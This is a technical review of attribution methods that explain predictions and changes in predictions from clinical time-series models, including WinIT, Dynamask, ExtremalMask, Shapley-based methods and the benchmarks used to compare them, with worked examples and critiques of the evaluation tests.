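FIT can credit a measurement only for a shift in the prediction that happens when the measurement arrives. Ordinary occlusion can miss a reading's effect for a different reason, which is that neighboring readings may have the same effect on the prediction. Suppose a model raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.30 if any pressure in the last four hours was below 70. A patient's pressure falls from 85 to 65 at 3 a.m. and stays there until 6 a.m. Replacing any one of the four low readings leaves the risk at 0.30, so occlusion gives each of them a score of zero.

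Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, deal with both problems in a method called WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). It removes a variable's readings from time $a$ up to the prediction at time $b$, then removes them from the next time step onward, and subtracts:

$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

$i(S)_a^b$ is the size of the change in the prediction when a generator replaces all readings of variable $S$ from time $a$ through time $b$. For the newest reading, where $a = b$, there is nothing to subtract.

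In the example, removing the readings from 3 to 6 a.m. lowers the risk by 0.20, if the generator continues the earlier pressure of 85. Removing only those from 4 to 6 a.m. does nothing, because the 3 a.m. reading is still low. The 3 a.m. reading therefore gets the whole 0.20 and the others get zero, which correctly identifies when the patient changed. (Leung and colleagues add up the changes over all outcomes, which would double these figures for a model that gives probabilities for both death and survival.)

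Each reading's score is its average effect on the predictions in a window of following time steps. A hospital explaining only the 6 a.m. prediction can use the scores for that prediction without averaging. The newest reading has only one prediction to average over anyway.

The delayed-spike test checks whether this works by repeating the simulated spike test, except that the label changes two steps after the spike. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each version.

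| Method | Label changes at the spike | Label changes two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |

With the delay, FIT ranked the true cause 168th out of 240 cells on average. This follows from FIT's definition, because the spike had not yet changed the prediction when the spike arrived. The table understates Dynamask's performance. Dynamask usually gave the spike its highest score, but its nearly all-or-nothing scores produce many ties.

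WinIT used a window of ten steps here. Its performance rose as the window grew to three steps, just enough to cover the delay, and then leveled off. On MIMIC-III, removing the measurements WinIT ranked highest had a larger effect than removing those ranked highest by FIT or Dynamask, and the window's length made little difference once it was long enough. The running time grows in proportion to the window's length.

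The subtraction makes the scores for a variable's readings in the window add up to the effect of removing them all together. Scores don't add up across variables. If the generator keeps the last readings, pressure and lactate each get 0.45 of a 0.50 rise, because WinIT removes one variable at a time and counts their joint effect twice. FIT tends to undercount joint effects because it adds one measurement at a time.

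WinIT avoids one of FIT's problems by keeping the other variables at their real values, so a variable that the model ignores gets a score of zero. But the generator can then produce unlikely combinations, such as normal blood pressure in a patient whose other readings all indicate shock.

WinIT also discards the direction of each change in risk, so the subtraction can produce misleading signs. If a low pressure raises the risk by 0.20 and the recovery an hour later lowers it by 0.20, removing both readings changes nothing, while removing only the second changes the risk by 0.20. The low pressure then scores −0.20 and the recovery +0.20, the reverse of their effects on risk. Keeping the sign of each change before subtracting would fix this, but Leung and colleagues tested only unsigned measures.

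### Dynamask: learning what to keep

The methods so far remove measurements one variable at a time, whereas a learned mask covers the whole record at once. The mask gives each cell a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the real value and 0 replaces it completely. An optimizer adjusts these numbers to hide as much of the record as possible without changing the prediction.

Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, builds its replacements from the same variable at nearby times, using a moving average or a blur. The optimizer minimizes

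$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \lVert \text{vecsort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

where $m_{t,i}$ is the mask value for variable $i$ at time $t$, and the $\lambda$ values set how much each penalty counts. The three parts are:

- **Error.** $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures how far the prediction from the masked record is from the original.
- **Area.** The second term sorts the mask values and compares them with $r_a$, a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up a chosen fraction $a$. This pushes the mask to keep that fraction of cells and hide the rest. Trying several fractions shows the smallest one that still preserves the prediction.
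- **Smoothness.** The last term penalizes differences between a variable's mask values in neighboring hours.

For pressure and lactate, a mask would mark both changes, because hiding either one lowers the risk. The mask doesn't have to divide the 0.40 that they share, but it doesn't show that they act together either. Mask values aren't shares of the prediction, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that a cell contributed twice as much as a cell with 0.4.

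Replacing a value with a local average is a reasonable way to show a doctor what has changed, but it can give a wrong account of why the risk is high. If a patient's heart rate has been 130 all day, the average is also 130, so replacing any reading changes nothing and the mask leaves heart rate out, even if it contributes to the risk.

The smoothness penalty relies on a stronger assumption, that whatever matters about a patient lasts for hours. A single marked hour in the middle of the record adds 2 to the penalty, one for the step up and one for the step down. Ten marked hours in a row also add 2, while ten separate ones add 20, so minimizing the penalty favors long stretches.

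This fits a night of low blood pressure, but not a brief abnormal heart rhythm or a single dose of a drug. In a forward-filled record, the penalty usefully groups a laboratory result with its copies. It can also shift some of a new result's importance to the old one, which hides when the change happened. Crabbé and van der Schaar present smoothness as an option for users who believe in it or prefer how the resulting map looks. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty and justifies it more firmly, on the grounds that meaningful features usually last for a stretch of time rather than appearing as isolated spikes.

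In their version of the hidden-state test, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that Dynamask marked 32 percent of the cells as important, close to the true share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87 percent. A map that highlights nearly everything is of little use at the bedside, although these percentages depend on the threshold for calling a cell important.

### ExtremalMask: learning what to put in the gaps

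Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, argues that a fixed local average can itself mislead. If a signal spikes regularly, averaging away one ordinary spike creates an unusual record, and the prediction may change because of the gap. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. His method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a small network to produce the replacements together with the mask:

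$$\Phi = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \text{NN}(x)$$

$$\text{loss} = \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \text{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\Phi)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the altered record and NN is the replacement network. The first term of the loss keeps the mask small, the second pushes the replacements toward zero, and the last keeps the prediction close to the original. Without the second term, the network could copy the real record, and the mask could hide everything while the prediction stayed the same. The loss has no area or smoothness term, so the mask can mark isolated readings.

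Enguehard tested ExtremalMask and Dynamask on a network that predicts death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. He replaced the 20 percent of cells that each method ranked highest with the patient's average for that variable. This switched the prediction between death and survival for about 1.9 percent of patients with ExtremalMask and 1.0 percent with Dynamask. When he used zeros instead, the figures were 5.7 and 2.5 percent. ExtremalMask found more influential cells, but most predictions stayed the same even with a fifth of the record replaced.

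A further comparison suggests that learning the replacements contributed little to the improvement over Dynamask. Enguehard fixed all the replacements at zero, which in this standardized data means the average patient. The prediction shifted by 0.116, measured by cross-entropy, compared with 0.118 for his main network, 0.122 for a network that used only past values, and 0.097 for Dynamask. He suggests that many variables hardly change during a stay, so substituting a patient's own average removes little information, while substituting the average patient's value removes more.

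That reasoning supports using ExtremalMask to explain a high risk, but not necessarily to explain a rise in risk. Comparing a patient with the average patient brings all the long-standing abnormalities that a clinician already knows about back into the explanation. The Delta-XAI wrapper can make a mask preserve the change in prediction, but it doesn't alter the replacement values.

Enguehard also found that hiding the last 12 hours of measurements turned every prediction of death into one of survival, while hiding early hours had little effect. Hiding the latest readings also removes the end of any trend, so the test can't establish his conclusion that the latest measurements matter more to this model than the patient's overall course.

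He acknowledges that the mask doesn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk, and calls this an inherent limit of such methods. But removing a measurement can show the direction, since simple occlusion gives a signed change in risk, as in the table of replacement values. FIT, WinIT and the masks lose the sign because of how they turn changes in the prediction into scores.

### Counterfactual explanations

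A counterfactual explanation is an altered record that would have led to a different prediction. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, give the usual definition, which is the cheapest change that switches the predicted class:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x) \neq f(x')$$

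*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose heart rate led to a prediction of "at risk", where slightly lowering one spike would change the prediction to normal. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) uses counterfactuals to find which changes would cancel a sepsis prediction and which would cause one for a borderline patient.

A counterfactual is expressed in clinical units, unlike an attribution. Suppose the hospital raises an alert when the risk in the pressure and lactate model passes 0.20. The patient with a risk of 0.60 would have stayed just below that threshold with either a current pressure of 83 or a lactate of 2.2. Smaller changes to both, to a pressure of about 77 and a lactate of about 2.8, would also bring the risk to about 0.20.

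Which of these is the smallest change depends on how size is measured. Altering one measurement is smaller if size is the sum of the alterations, each as a fraction of the patient's own change, while altering both is smaller if size is the sum of the squares of those fractions. A display that shows only the smallest change could lead readers to think that pressure alone was responsible, when altering lactate alone would have worked just as well.

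Chukwu and colleagues object that most methods for time series treat the values as if they could change independently. In their example from diabetes care, eating fewer carbohydrates now would also change later glucose readings. They recommend changing the record at one time point, modeling the effects on later values, and then running the classifier. This matters most if the patient or doctor will treat the counterfactual as advice. An unrealistic edit can still help show what the model responds to, as long as it isn't taken as a treatment plan.

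They also tested four methods on four datasets of short recordings, three of them heart tracings, using 100 randomly chosen cases for each method and dataset. Some methods often failed to switch the prediction. AB-CF, which replaces influential segments, failed on 40 of 100 cases in one dataset and none in another. Small random disturbances also undid many of the successful counterfactuals, which is a concern for hospital data because measurements are never exact.

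Zheng and colleagues try to make counterfactuals more stable by combining them with attribution. Their method, TimeX++, learns a mask of the important cells and changes only those cells to create the counterfactual. On heart tracings, it changed 8 percent of the cells, compared with 100 percent for an older method, CoMTE. But it reached the intended prediction in only 85 percent of cases, while CoMTE always did, and it made larger changes to individual cells.

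The paper describes the counterfactual as causal verification of the attribution. The counterfactual can verify that changing the marked cells changes the model's output, but not that the same change would help a patient. The paper's medical data are single-channel heart and brain signals, so the method still needs testing on records that mix vital signs with occasional blood tests.

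## Sharing a change among new measurements with Shapley values

Undoing one change at a time counts the joint effect of pressure and lactate twice, and making one change at a time leaves it out. The Shapley value avoids both errors by averaging a measurement's contribution over every order in which the model could have received the new results. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to divide their winnings. In a hospital model, it divides the change in the risk score among the measurements.

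### Averaging over orders

The invented patient's risk is 0.10 on the earlier, stable record. We then reveal the new results one by one. If the pressure of 65 comes first, it raises the risk by 0.05 to 0.15, and the lactate of 4 then raises it by 0.45 to 0.60. If the lactate comes first, it adds 0.05 and the pressure then adds 0.45.

| Order | Credit to pressure | Credit to lactate |
|---|---|---|
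| Pressure first | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Lactate first | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each order accounts for the whole rise of 0.50, so the averages do too. For $n$ measurements, the Shapley value of measurement $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the measurements in the set $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

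*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) lists the properties that make this rule attractive, including completeness (which it calls efficiency) and a guarantee that a measurement with no effect on $v$ gets zero.

The usefulness of that guarantee depends on how $v$ handles unknown measurements. *DynSHAP* (2026) draws them from a distribution that depends on the known values, because readings in a patient's history are correlated. This makes the altered records look more realistic, but it can also give credit to a variable that the model ignores, as FIT's generator can.

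### What an equal split hides

The rule gives pressure and lactate half of their joint effect each, and the result no longer shows that there was a joint effect. Four quite different models produce the same explanation for this patient:

| Model | Risk if only one of the two changes | Risk if both change | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 + 0.50ab$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $0.10 + 0.05a + 0.05b + 0.40ab$ | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
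| $0.10 + 0.25a + 0.25b$ | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $0.10 + 0.50(a + b - ab)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The model in the top row raises the risk only when both changes are present, while the model in the bottom row raises it when either one is. If the patient's pressure recovered and the lactate stayed high, the top model's score would drop back to 0.10 and the bottom model's would stay at 0.60. A doctor who saw only the two Shapley values could not tell which of these would happen.

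A display could fix much of this with little extra computation by also showing the risk with each change alone, because the Shapley calculation already runs the model on those records.

### The cost of every combination, and TimeSHAP

An exact calculation needs one model run for each subset of the $n$ new measurements, or $2^n$ runs, because $v$ depends only on which measurements are known, not on their order. Two measurements take four runs, and ten take 1,024, although ten measurements can arrive in 3.6 million orders. With 32 variables, the count reaches 4.3 billion. Treating each hourly row of a 48-hour window as one unit still takes 281 trillion runs.

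Most software therefore estimates Shapley values by sampling. Kernel SHAP runs the model on randomly chosen subsets and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Users often pair each sampled subset with its complement. Fumagalli et al. (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that this pairing gives the same estimates as fitting a formula that also includes pairwise interactions, which helps explain why it works so well. Orders can be paired in the same way. Averaging the results from one order and its reverse gives exactly 0.25 each for pressure and lactate, and would give exact Shapley values for any model whose interactions involve only pairs.

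Another way to save runs is to have fewer players. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted Kernel SHAP to recurrent networks at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their method switches off a whole variable or a whole time step by replacing it with averages from the training data. It also merges old events into one block, in three steps:

1. Split the sequence into an old part and a recent part, starting with only the latest event in the recent part.
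2. Compute exact Shapley values for the two parts, which takes only four combinations.
3. Move the split back in time until the old part's value is smaller than a tolerance, here 0.025. From then on, treat the old part as a single player.

To score single cells, the method separates out only those where an important variable meets an important event, and groups the rest.

Bento and colleagues tested the merging on 1,000 sequences that a model had flagged as bank-account takeovers. It cut the median length from 138.5 events to 14. A budget of 32,000 combinations allows exact values for sequences of up to about 15 events, so the share of sequences with exact values rose from 10 to 58.3 percent. The estimates also varied less between runs, though they still varied widely. Over ten runs, the standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean.

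The old block's value is a net figure, which is a risk for patient records because opposing effects can cancel. If an old lactate result adds 0.20 to the score and an old improvement in oxygen subtracts 0.19, the block's value can be 0.01. The method would then merge two important measurements as though neither mattered.

The fraud results show why explanations should include older events. On average, the latest event accounted for only 41 percent of the score. In one sequence with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48.

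Later work applies this approach to patients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive care and explains the prediction at every time step, using all the steps up to that point. *DynSurvX* (2026) first gives each variable's whole history one Shapley value, then splits the history into time intervals and gives each interval its own value. Both explain scores, not changes in scores, so a doctor who asks about a change would still have to compare two explanations or use the Delta-XAI wrapper.

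### How DeltaSHAP works

*DeltaSHAP*, which four of the six researchers behind Delta-XAI published earlier, cuts the number of players much further. Only measurements from the newest time step can receive credit. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Find the difference to explain.** Run the model on the current window, then run it again with every new measurement replaced by the patient's last recorded value. The difference between the two outputs is $\Delta$.
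2. **List what staff measured.** A variable with no new reading gets zero, because its cell already holds a copy of an old value.
3. **Sample orders.** Put the new measurements in a random order, reveal them one at a time, and credit each with the change in risk when it appears. Average over 25 orders.
4. **Rescale** the averages so that they add up to $\Delta$.

Suppose that pressure comes first in 13 of the 25 orders for the invented patient. Pressure then gets 0.242 and lactate 0.258, close to the exact value of 0.25 each. These add up to 0.50 before any rescaling because every order has the same start and end points, so step 4 corrects only rounding error.

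Sampling random orders is often unnecessary. If a nurse records six vital signs in an hour and no laboratory results arrive, there are only 64 subsets of the new measurements, so the exact calculation takes fewer model runs than sampling 25 orders. Sampling 25 orders starts to save runs at eight new measurements.

Unlike FIT and WinIT, the method keeps the direction of each effect. In one MIMIC-III case, a drop in oxygen saturation from 92 to 60 percent raised the predicted risk, and in another a recovery from 60 to 98 percent lowered it. These explanations are plausible, but any reasonable method should get such cases right.

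### The 62 percent and the 33 percent

The DeltaSHAP paper compares its method with eight others on an LSTM that predicts decompensation (death within 24 hours) on MIMIC-III and sepsis within 12 hours on PhysioNet 2019. As in the SWING tests, it forward-fills the highest-ranked measurements and adds up how far the prediction moves, but it fills only the newest row, and at most a quarter of the values measured there. The score averages the running totals, so the top-ranked measurements count most. The paper then repeats the test from the bottom of the ranking, where less movement is better. All the movement scores below are multiplied by 10,000.

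| | *DeltaSHAP* | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, highest-ranked | 22.59 | 13.95 (DeepLIFT) |
| MIMIC-III, lowest-ranked | 3.04 | 14.14 (occlusion) |
| PhysioNet 2019, highest-ranked | 3.68 | 3.27 (augmented occlusion) |
| PhysioNet 2019, lowest-ranked | 0.89 | 1.03 (augmented occlusion) |
| MIMIC-III, seconds per explanation | 0.02 | 0.03 (DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP) |

The claimed 62 percent improvement comes from comparing 22.59 with 13.95. The same comparison on PhysioNet 2019 gives 13 percent, so the *DeltaSHAP* poster overstates the improvement by claiming 62 percent "across clinical benchmarks". DeltaSHAP also wasn't the best method on every measure. On MIMIC-III, removing FIT's top measurements reduced the area under the ROC curve slightly more than removing DeltaSHAP's, and both FIT and augmented occlusion did better on the precision-recall curve for sepsis.

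More importantly, the test replaces measurements by forward filling, as DeltaSHAP does when it computes attributions. Most of the rival methods instead compare the record with zeros, random values or a generator's output. They also score worse whenever they rank a copied value highly, since forward-filling a copy changes nothing.

In the team's ablation, DeltaSHAP's score on MIMIC-III fell from 22.58 to 8.49 when zeros replaced forward filling, which put it below six of the eight rival methods. The score fell only to 22.14 when the team used a single random order instead of 25. Forward filling therefore accounts for nearly all of DeltaSHAP's lead, while averaging over orders, the step that makes it a Shapley method, adds very little. Plain occlusion with forward filling might have done almost as well, but the team didn't report that comparison.

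Forward filling can still be a reasonable choice for explaining a change. Averaging over orders still matters when a display shows amounts, because a single randomly chosen order would give pressure either 0.05 or 0.45.

The 33 percent time saving is the difference between 0.02 and 0.03 seconds, both rounded to two decimal places. In the ablation, DeltaSHAP takes 0.05 seconds with the same default of 25 orders, which would make it slower than DeepLIFT. All of these times are short enough for bedside use. Augmented occlusion, which takes almost 40 seconds, is the only method in the comparison slow enough to delay a doctor.

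Kim and colleagues cite DeltaSHAP in their later paper but do not include it among the 14 methods they test, so how it compares with SWING is unknown.

### Changes that the newest measurements cannot explain

DeltaSHAP computes $\Delta$ from two model runs on the current window, but the previous score on the clinician's screen came from a window that ended an hour earlier. Moving the window can change the score even if every new reading repeats the last one, so $\Delta$ usually differs from the change the clinician sees.

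The earlier example, where the score is 0.02 times the latest reading plus 0.01 times the previous one, shows how large the gap can be. For readings of 5, 10 and 20, the score is 0.50. Replacing the 20 with another 10 lowers it to 0.30, so the 20 gets a credit of 0.20. If the first reading were 70 instead of 5, the credit would be the same, even though the displayed score would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.50 when the 20 arrived.

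| Readings | Change on the screen | Credit to the 20 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 70, 10, 20 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.60 |

The remainder combines the other two parts of the Delta-XAI decomposition: the delayed effects of older readings and the loss of readings that have left the window. The DeltaSHAP paper acknowledges that the method may miss delayed effects. Kim and colleagues give an extreme, constructed example in which a patient's risk rises from 80 to 85 percent although no new measurements have arrived. DeltaSHAP would have no new measurements to credit, and its $\Delta$ would be zero.

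The remainder would be easy to show, because the hospital already has the previous score and DeltaSHAP computes the score with the new readings held at their old values. Subtracting the first from the second gives the remainder, which could appear as one extra line on the display, such as "older data and the passage of time: −0.60".

With that line, DeltaSHAP is a reasonable choice for explaining an alert that goes off just after new results come in, provided that the remainder is small. The clinician has probably seen the older data already and wants to know which of the new results set off the alert. DeltaSHAP is a poor choice when the score moves without new results, or when the score falls because an alarming reading has dropped out of the window. In the second row of the table, for example, the risk score falls, but the clinician would see it explained by a measurement that raised it.

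It also works poorly for a slow decline. If a patient's blood pressure drifts down over a 12-hour night, the readings from the last hour may account for very little of the rise in predicted risk since the evening round. The players can come from more than one row, though. A hospital could count every result since the last review as new, and hold the unrevealed ones at their values from that review, as Hardt and colleagues do for temporal integrated gradients. With 40 new results and 25 orders, this would take about 1,000 model runs per explanation. The DeltaSHAP experiments cover only the newest row, so this version would need its own tests.

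## Testing whether an attribution matches the model

DeltaSHAP's advantage over the other methods depended mostly on how the test replaced deleted measurements, and most comparisons of attribution methods have a similar weakness. The correct attribution for a trained network is unknown, so researchers mostly rely on removal tests like the one Fan and colleagues used. If an attribution is correct, deleting the highest-ranked measurements should change the prediction, and deleting the lowest-ranked ones should not. The result also depends on how many measurements the researchers delete at once and what they replace them with.

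### Removing one measurement at a time

Suppose a fall in blood pressure adds 0.20 to a patient's predicted risk, and a better oxygen level subtracts 0.20. An attribution that ranks these two readings first is correct. But if a test deletes both at once and measures the change in risk, the two effects cancel and the attribution scores 0. A poor attribution that picked two minor readings, each adding 0.03, would score higher, at 0.06.

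Jang and colleagues solve this by deleting the cells one after another and adding up the size of every movement, which gives 0.40 in the example. Kim and colleagues apply the same measure, the cumulative prediction difference, to a prediction change $g$:

$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lVert g(X_k^{\uparrow}) - g(X_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \rVert_1$$

$X_k^{\uparrow}$ is the record with the $k$ highest-ranked cells replaced, and $K$ is usually 50. The double bars denote the sum of the sizes of the changes over all outcomes, so each change is counted twice if the model gives probabilities for both death and survival. The cumulative prediction preservation is the same sum with the lowest-ranked cells replaced instead. A good attribution has a high difference score and, despite the name, a low preservation score.

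Which attribution ranking tests better can depend on whether cells are deleted together or one at a time. Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated-gradients attributions for MIMIC-III deaths by signed value and by absolute value. When they deleted the top 10 percent of cells together, the signed ranking changed 14.5 percent of the predictions and the unsigned one only 2.6 percent. When they deleted 50 cells one by one, the unsigned ranking did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248. A doctor needs the signed ranking to see what is pushing the risk up, while the unsigned one is for an engineer who wants to know everything the model responds to.

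The cumulative score adds up the sizes of all changes in the prediction, whether up or down. Alternating between cells that raise the predicted risk and cells that lower it could inflate the score, so Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs of the attributions to order the cells.

Deleting single cells can also penalize a correct attribution. In the earlier example of a pressure that stays below 70 from 3 to 6 a.m., WinIT correctly gives all the credit to the 3 a.m. reading, but deleting that reading alone does not change the prediction. The correct attribution scores zero unless the other three low readings are also among the 50 deleted cells.

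### How the replacement value changes the result

Kim and colleagues ran the test on SWING's attributions for an LSTM on MIMIC-III, using three replacements. They also gave each replacement an out-of-distribution score based on a generative model's error. A higher score means a less realistic record.

| Replacement | Cumulative prediction difference (× 1,000) | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
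| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Forward filling | 12.98 | 0.093 |

The attributions are the same in every row, but filling in zeros changes the prediction more than twice as much as forward filling does. Kim and colleagues conclude that filling in zeros or averages exaggerates the effect by creating unrealistic records, and they use forward filling for the rest of their tests.

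That is a sensible choice, but forward filling also removes less information. If a reading hasn't changed for hours, forward filling leaves the record as it was, which is realistic but tests nothing. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in image recognition, where replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. None of the existing replacements it tested did well at both removing information and keeping the image realistic.

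The replacement can also determine which method scores best. Suppose a model computes the risk as 0.02 × lactate + 0.002 × heart rate. Lactate has just risen from 2 to 4, and heart rate from 118 to 120.

| Replacement | Movement after deleting lactate | Movement after deleting heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average patient (lactate 1.5, heart rate 85) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Last reading | 0.04 | 0.004 |

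The best attribution ranks heart rate first when the tester replaces deleted cells with zeros or averages, but ranks lactate first, by a factor of ten, when the tester uses forward filling. In a linear model like this one, deleting a cell changes the score by exactly the amount that integrated gradients attributes to that cell when the reference input is the replacement value. Therefore, whichever replacement the tester picks, no attribution can do better on the test than integrated gradients with a matching reference.

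Picard and colleagues prove related results for linear models. Occlusion and integrated gradients are optimal when inputs are replaced with zeros, whereas the plain gradient is optimal when random noise is added. When they tested more than 15 methods on a deep image network, the ranking again depended heavily on how inputs were replaced.

The same thing happens with patient records. Jang and colleagues compared two methods that learn masks, ContraLSP and TimeX++, on predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. ContraLSP scored higher when the gaps were filled with averages (0.048 against 0.017), but TimeX++ scored higher when they were filled with zeros (0.074 against 0.051).

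### The Delta-XAI benchmark

The largest comparison of methods for explaining prediction changes is the one in which Kim and colleagues tested SWING against 14 others. Their main test used five predictions from each of 6,221 MIMIC-III records and an LSTM that predicts death within 24 hours. The two times were one hour apart, and forward filling replaced the deleted cells. These are some of the results, with the movements multiplied by 1,000:

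| Method | Highest-ranked 50 (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked 50 (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
| ExtremalMask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 0.08 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion | 13.14 | 44.02 | 0.26 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 0.06 |
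| LIME | 2.26 | 32.46 | 0.02 |

The last column is the correlation between the size of each attribution and how much the prediction moves when its cell is deleted. SWING came first in all three columns. It also had the highest difference score on PhysioNet 2019 (3.10, against 2.73 for TIMING) and on two other kinds of network trained on MIMIC-III.

SWING's score of 23.87 is nearly double the 12.98 reported in the comparison of replacements, although both scores use forward filling with an LSTM on MIMIC-III. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it's safer to compare figures only within one table.

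For all 14 methods compared with SWING, the 50 lowest-ranked cells affected the prediction change more than the 50 highest-ranked cells did. Either all 14 methods rank measurements backwards, or the test doesn't suit them.

The test is at least part of the problem. Suppose a patient's heart rate has just come down from 130 to the average. In standardized data the new reading is zero, so integrated gradients with a zero reference assign it zero attribution and rank it last. Forward filling then replaces it with the earlier 130, and the predicted risk may jump. SWING's reference is the window from an hour earlier, which is close to what forward filling produces. If a variable has been steady for hours, SWING assigns its recent readings zero attribution, and forward filling them changes nothing.

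This would help SWING most at the bottom of the ranking. The ablation over 24 hours fits that explanation, since removing the past reference hardly affected the highest-ranked score but made the lowest-ranked one about a third worse.

The patient's last reading is still a natural reference for explaining a change, and forward filling is a natural way to test for one. But the benchmark is stronger evidence that SWING finds readings whose latest change moved the prediction than that it is the most faithful method in general. A simple control that would help separate these claims is to rank the cells without the model, by how much each reading differs from the previous one. If that ranking scored nearly as well as SWING, the benchmark would mostly be measuring how well methods find changes in the data. None of the 15 entries is a control of this kind.

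The measures also come from researchers whose own methods score best on them. The TIMING team introduced the two cumulative scores in the paper that presents TIMING, which had the best difference score there, and then helped to extend them in the paper that presents SWING. Their argument about effects that cancel out is sound, but the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Jang and colleagues deleted the top 20 percent of cells all at once, the predicted probability fell by 0.234 with ExtremalMask and by 0.001 with integrated gradients. On their cumulative measure with 50 cells, integrated gradients scored 0.342 and ExtremalMask scored 0.204.

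SWING doesn't have the best score on every measure in its own paper. Kim and colleagues also average each cell's attributions over neighboring predictions before ranking the cells. WinIT has a better score than SWING on the resulting "macro" difference measure (24.87, against 22.27), perhaps because WinIT's scores were already averages over several predictions. FIT, near the bottom of the main table, has the best macro score for the lowest-ranked cells (12.07, against 18.20 for SWING).

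SWING also loses its lead on the highest-ranked cells over longer intervals. With the two times six hours apart, WinIT scored 52.98, TIMING 52.76 and SWING 51.46. With 24 hours between them, even integrated gradients with a zero reference scored higher than SWING, at 45.75 against 41.07. SWING kept its lead on the lowest-ranked cells at both intervals.

The ranking of the other methods also changes between tests. WinIT beats integrated gradients in this benchmark, but in Jang and colleagues' test of single predictions, WinIT scored 0.020 and integrated gradients scored 0.342. The two tests used different tasks, networks and replacements, so it isn't clear which of these caused the reversal.

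The strongest evidence for SWING comes from the hours in which the risk score changed by at least 10 percentage points, which Kim and colleagues report separately. SWING scored 397 in these hours, WinIT 341 and integrated gradients 281. Clinicians are most likely to ask about changes this large, but judging by the published averages, they make up fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases tested. Nearly nine-tenths of SWING's overall score comes from hours in which the risk changed by less.

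### Fourteen methods judged by eye

Yadav and Subbian reached a very different conclusion and recommend learned masks. They applied 14 methods, not including SWING, to a CrossFormer's predictions of circulatory failure within the next 12 hours on HiRID. CrossFormer is a Transformer variant for data with many variables. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 68, compared with 35 for a standard Transformer, so it performed well enough to be worth explaining. They chose two patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of failure, and judged the heat maps by eye.

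Each record has 231 variables at 2,016 five-minute steps, or 465,696 cells. The gradient, Shapley and removal maps changed sharply between neighboring steps. The gradient and Shapley methods put most of their weight on the current step and almost none on the hours before the failure. Maps made by deleting one cell at a time looked like random noise. RETAIN's attributions were smooth over time, but the large ones appeared only after the failure had begun. Dynamask and ExtremalMask gave the smoothest maps, with attributions that grew as the failure approached.

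Smoothness makes an attribution map easier to read but doesn't show that the map matches the model. A method that gave the same scores at every hour for every patient would produce perfectly smooth maps whatever the model did. Dynamask's training penalizes differences between neighboring hours, so its maps would tend to be smooth even if the model reacted to sudden events.

A jump between two maps can also be faithful to the model. In the earlier model whose score is 0.02 times the latest reading plus 0.01 times the previous one, each reading's attribution halves when the next one arrives, even if the patient's readings and risk stay the same. This probably explains some of the jumping in the gradient maps for HiRID, since they were concentrated on the current step. Aligning the two maps by the age of each reading, instead of by clock time, would show how much of the jump remains.

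RETAIN's late attributions are also hard to interpret. RETAIN has its own architecture, so its attributions describe a different model from the CrossFormer. They could accurately describe a model that responds mainly to failure that is already under way.

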